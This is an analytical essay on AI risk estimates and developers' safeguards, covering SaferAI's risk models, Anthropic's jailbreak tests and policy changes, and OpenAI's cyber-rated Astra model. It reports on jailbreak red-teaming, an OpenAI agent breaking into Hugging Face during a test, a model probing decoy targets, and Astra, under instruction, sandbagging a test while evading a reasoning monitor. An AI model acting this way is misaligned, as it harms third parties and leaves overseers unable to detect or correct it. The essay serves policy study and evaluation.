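A single multiplier would also be crude. A filter might stop an amateur but barely slow down state hackers. It might block requests for malicious code but let through a request for a polite email about an invoice, which is all a phishing attack needs. Account bans would mainly reduce the number of attempts. Estimating a safeguard's effect separately for each type of attacker and each part of the attack would be better, and the structure of SaferAI's risk models would allow this. But it would require many more estimates from experts, who are already scarce.

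Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) built on SaferAI's method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by adding a multiplier for how a developer releases its model. The multiplier is 1 for release through a public service and less than 1 for release to vetted customers. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. They describe their values as illustrative and say that the evidence is weakest for this part of the calculation. They would like to replace their assumptions with audited measurements of how well safeguards perform.

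### Can the estimates be trusted?

SaferAI has conceded much of the case against its numbers. Four of its staff and seven others wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. The paper acknowledges that specialists don't agree on what good AI risk modeling looks like. That disagreement is a problem for the EU's Code of Practice, which tells developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them.

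Even for hacking, there is little data on how often each stage of an attack fails, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. The count of ten ransomware gangs depends on a series of assumptions, several of which are little more than guesses. For biological weapons, there are hardly any attacks to learn from. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk so far, but this is little help in estimating what a much more capable model would change. When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological risks, they found too little evidence to justify any numerical threshold. This is a serious limitation, since biological weapons were the first danger for which developers came to rely on safeguards.

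SaferAI answers that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgment where it lacks data. But the experts in the cyber study were not obviously reliable. One estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Experts should have been less confident in estimates that were far from the group's average. Some were, but for others, confidence was almost unrelated to that distance. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Averaging several people's estimates reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share.

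Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody can list most of the ways an AI system might fail, because it handles almost any task and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Engineers can do this for a reactor or an aircraft because they designed the parts and know the conditions in which it will operate. A low estimate of an AI system's residual risk therefore covers only the scenarios that someone thought to model. Campos and colleagues propose having testers search for unexpected dangers and updating the risk model whenever they find one. This helps, but it can't show that the testers found every danger.

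In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine estimates of risk with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, want the same for AI but say that the opacity of current systems makes strong guarantees hard to give. They call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

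The remaining worry is false precision. A figure such as "0.01 percent a year" sounds like a measurement even when it is calculated from a series of guesses, and a developer could adjust the guesses until the result fell below its risk tolerance. Murray and colleagues publish their ranges and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope specific figures will help experts see exactly where they disagree, which vague wording can't do. One compromise is to use broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that does this.

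How much the uncertainty matters depends on what the numbers are for. The range for ransomware with the AI of 2025 spans a factor of about 200. If the unprotected risk in the invented case were just as uncertain, say from 0.1 to 20 percent a year, the safeguards would have to remove between 90 and 99.95 percent of it to meet the tolerance. A developer whose safeguards remove 99 percent could not honestly say that it had met its tolerance. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. But a developer whose safeguards remove only half the risk would fall short anywhere in that range, so even very rough numbers can sometimes show that safeguards are inadequate.

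## What developers offer as evidence, and why they resist fixed numbers

SaferAI rates companies on what they promise, not on what their tests have found. The fullest early account of such tests is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), dated May, when the company released Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic argues that its protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are strong enough for release.

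### The threats Anthropic considered

Anthropic had promised to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models' dangerous abilities. It took this to mean finding the most likely ways a model could help someone get and use such a weapon, and putting significant obstacles in place against them. It declined to set a numerical target because the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It also rejected a stricter reading that would require it to block every unlikely route or stop every attack, because it thought the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

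Anthropic had in mind an attacker with a basic scientific education who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. That person would need a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field and leaves the answers nearly as good as an unprotected model's. In 2025 anyone could find universal jailbreaks for most AI models online, and Anthropic wanted to block this method of attack more than any other.

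Anthropic considered six other routes and judged them all unlikely. An attacker might discover a jailbreak alone, get one privately from someone else, abuse an exemption meant for a vetted customer, or piece together help from harmless-looking questions. The attacker might also steal the model's weights, or use a copy that another thief has made available. Anthropic briefly discussed this last possibility, although Stein-Perlman wrote that companies avoid discussing it. It reasoned that the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That is not very reassuring, since a company can't easily recall a file once people have copied it.

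Anthropic conceded that its protection was weaker against anyone who needs only a little help. A novice might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without further help from AI. Anthropic thought this less likely than a novice asking a long series of questions, but said it could not be confident, and left such cases out of its main analysis.

### What the tests found

In a public challenge, people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. But one success may be enough if the person posts the method online, so the hours of work are a better measure of the protection than the low number of winners. Anthropic warned that the filters in its released products were smaller than those in the challenge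 and meant to block fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to beat.

Anthropic then ran automated tests on the filters it planned to release. The filters blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3 percent of attacks from an earlier bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws), while an older version blocked 93.1 percent. These percentages are close to what SaferAI calls a key control indicator. But Anthropic had not said beforehand what percentage would count as a pass, and because the 10,000 prompts were variations on only 25 questions, they were far from independent tests.

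A small experiment came closest to measuring what the safeguards achieve. Anthropic gave 24 people with a scientific background, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had a protected model and a working jailbreak made by an expert. The group with the unprotected model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group did not do measurably better than the search group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

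This evidence is valuable because it concerns what people could do with the model rather than how many requests a filter stopped. It suggests that the model may be much less useful to an attacker who gets past the safeguards. But groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic tested only one jailbreak, which it said might not be typical.

Anthropic also tested how fast it could repair its filters. It trained a new filter on variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Building and testing the new filter took a few hours, though putting it into use could take days. The new filter also raised the false alarm rate from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on some sets of advanced biology questions.

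### "Greatly reduce risk"

From all this, Anthropic concluded that its safeguards "greatly reduce risk" from publicly available jailbreaks. It was more specific in one estimate, expecting effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

A novice working on a weapon for 60 days would then have a jailbroken model for 6 to 12 of them. If the model's help is equally useful every day, the safeguards remove 80 to 90 percent of it, or more if the jailbreak also makes the answers worse. The reduction is smaller for someone who can save up questions for the days when the jailbreak works, and larger for someone who needs steady advice. SaferAI could base a risk estimate on a figure like this.

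Anthropic's figure was a forecast rather than a measurement, and it covered only one of the seven routes. The company gave no probabilities for the other six and no tolerance to compare the total against. But it said that if jailbreaks turned out to be available far more often than it expected, it would very likely notice and consider costly countermeasures. That gives outsiders something to check if Anthropic publishes how often jailbreaks have been available.

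Reviewing the four leading companies that August, Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their protections against misuse were fairly robust, though not a complete and valid safety case. For some companies, he found it unclear whether the protections were always switched on. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards. xAI said that its model answered only 1 percent of harmful requests even with a jailbreak, which he found dubious because the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent. (He allowed that xAI might have meant its safeguards to be narrow.)

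Stein-Perlman was harsher about security. RAND, an American research organization, grades protection against theft of model weights from SL1 to SL5, and he thought the models of 2025 called for SL3. DeepMind claimed SL2, which he believed but considered too low. OpenAI gave no details, and he guessed it was slightly above SL2. xAI said it could stop any motivated attacker short of a state, which he found very implausible. Anthropic claimed protection against organized criminals and corporate spies, which he thought would be adequate if true. But just before its security standard took effect, Anthropic had changed it to exclude insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights. Many outsiders could hack such an insider and get the same access.

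A company can support claims about its filters in public more easily than claims about its security. It can invite hundreds of strangers to attack a filter and publish the results, but publishing a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help people steal them.

### The case against fixed commitments

Anthropic's 2023 policy followed the if-then rule. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) explained why it no longer thought the rule could work for the most capable models.

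One reason developers resist fixed numbers is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model that does well on these tests may not be able to help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. The company applied its stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but found that uncertain evidence was a poor argument for persuading governments and rivals to do the same.

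The technology also changed while the policy was in force. In 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. A company that had fixed every safeguard in 2023 might have spent its effort on the wrong ones. Anthropic had left its highest safety levels largely undefined for this reason.

Some safeguards may also be more than any one company can achieve alone. RAND says SL5, its security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible," and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time such protection became necessary, but governments have moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the purpose of its policy.

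Finally, a company that holds back alone may not make anyone much safer. Suppose four developers offer models that are equally good at helping criminals, and the criminals use whichever has the weakest safeguards. If one of the other three makes its filter ten times better, the total risk hardly changes. If that company instead stops releasing models, it also loses its influence over the rest of the industry. This reasoning underlies the clauses that let developers relax their safeguards when a competitor lacks comparable ones. Stein-Perlman accepts some of it, since he thinks that filters on a company's own service matter less when attackers can turn to poorly protected models elsewhere, and that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone while less careful rivals rush ahead.

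These are serious arguments, but they count against some of SaferAI's demands more than others. They explain why a company might hesitate to promise a particular level of protection years ahead. The company can still report how well its current safeguards work. Even if it can't tell whether a model is dangerous, which is the "if" half of the if-then rule, it can measure what its filters stop. A developer that can't keep out state hackers can also admit it and estimate the consequences.

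The argument about competitors is limited too, because it works only if attackers can get similar help elsewhere, so the company with the most capable model can't rely on it. If every company used it, each one's standards could also drift toward those of the least careful. OpenAI's clause partly guards against this by requiring the company both to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and to judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

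### What replaced the old levels

Under version 3.0, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and promises to grade its own progress toward them. One goal is an attack-testing method that finds more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined.

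Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, assess the overall risk, and describe any gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic regards its 2025 safeguards report as a forerunner of these reports. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must be free of major conflicts of interest. As of February 2026, none of its models required such a review, though it was running trials.

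An overall assessment of risk is closer to what SaferAI wants than a statement that a company has met its own standard. But Anthropic gave up a requirement that, by its own account, had pushed it to develop better filters, because it could not release certain models without them. It hopes that public goals will have a similar effect, but a company that misses a public goal can still release the model.

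Six months before the change, Stein-Perlman had predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans for costly security. He wanted any company that couldn't afford SL5 to say publicly that the industry's security was bad because everyone was rushing, and to try to coordinate with other companies. If Anthropic is frank in its Risk Reports about the gaps, it will be doing part of what he wanted.

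### How OpenAI judged Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra the same. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now believed "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

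That phrase comes from the company's own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group also "assesses residual risk", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI does consider the quantity that SaferAI asks about. But when it announced its decision on Astra, it gave no probability of severe harm and no test score that the safeguards had to reach.

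OpenAI did publish test results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this large improvement probably comes from how OpenAI builds such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company had other AI models write jailbreak prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

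Both figures describe the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and a stricter refusal policy for accounts that look risky, so the share of requests that would succeed in practice is lower than the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse, though the tests can't measure how much lower. OpenAI also ran tests in which an attacker adapts over several turns and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt. These tests are a better guide to how Astra handles persistent attackers, and it improved on earlier models in them too.

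OpenAI also had to guard against the model itself. After its agent hacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI built a similar test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI later updated the system card to caution that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The results for monitoring were worse. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test and hide this from a monitor that read its written reasoning. On one set of questions, the monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions in this test, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the decoys.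 Still, one of OpenAI's safeguards weakened as its model became more capable, and the company deserves credit for publishing the figures.

The Hugging Face break-in also showed how much depends on whether safeguards are running. OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but they were off as part of the testing procedure, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. A safeguard that stops 99.9 percent of attacks in customers' accounts gives no protection in a test environment where staff have switched it off, so a complete estimate of residual risk would have to include both settings.

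Developers are also wary of a fixed target because stricter safeguards can block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes do this, even to work unrelated to security, and it at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fried notes that this also prevents some defenders from fixing flaws in their own systems. Because a developer could block every dangerous request by blocking all requests, a sensible target would also limit how much legitimate work the safeguards may stop.

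### Safety cases as a "north star"

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

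*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes some strong checks in OpenAI's guidelines. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm. OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published them.

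A veto and a dissenting report make it harder for a team to convince itself with a weak argument. But neither sets a limit on acceptable risk, so two careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree. The guidelines also cover training, while most of SaferAI's complaint is about releasing models to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of protection against both misuse and misalignment at the release stage.

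### Why a lower score is not yet a lower risk

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has published a figure for the effect of a single safeguard. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This kind of safeguard is especially useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, as they can with this one, because users can remove a filter but can't simply switch on knowledge that the model never acquired. (They may be able to train it on the missing material themselves.)

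The model now fails 19 percent of the tasks instead of 9.5 percent, but the damage attackers do may not fall by half, or even by 10 percent. If the newly failed tasks are the hardest ones, the change might keep amateurs from attacks that only experts could manage without the model's help, but if they are scattered among the easy ones, an attacker can usually find another way in. To work out how much the risk has fallen, someone would have to estimate which attacks depend on the lost abilities, who would attempt them, and how easily those people could use another model.

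A score can also fall while the danger stays the same. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, well below the experts' 80. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90. The higher figure is deliberately cautious, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. Still, the gap shows that the lower figure is a poor guide to what someone could get from the model after a successful jailbreak.

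Testers need results without safeguards, to show how much harm could follow if the protection fails, and results with them, to show how often it fails. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, one version of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing and two versions with safeguards. If people of similar skill attempted the same tasks with each version, as in Anthropic's trial with 24 novices, the difference in their results would directly measure the safeguards' effect. That measurement would not be an estimate of risk, but it would replace one of the guesses that such an estimate now needs.
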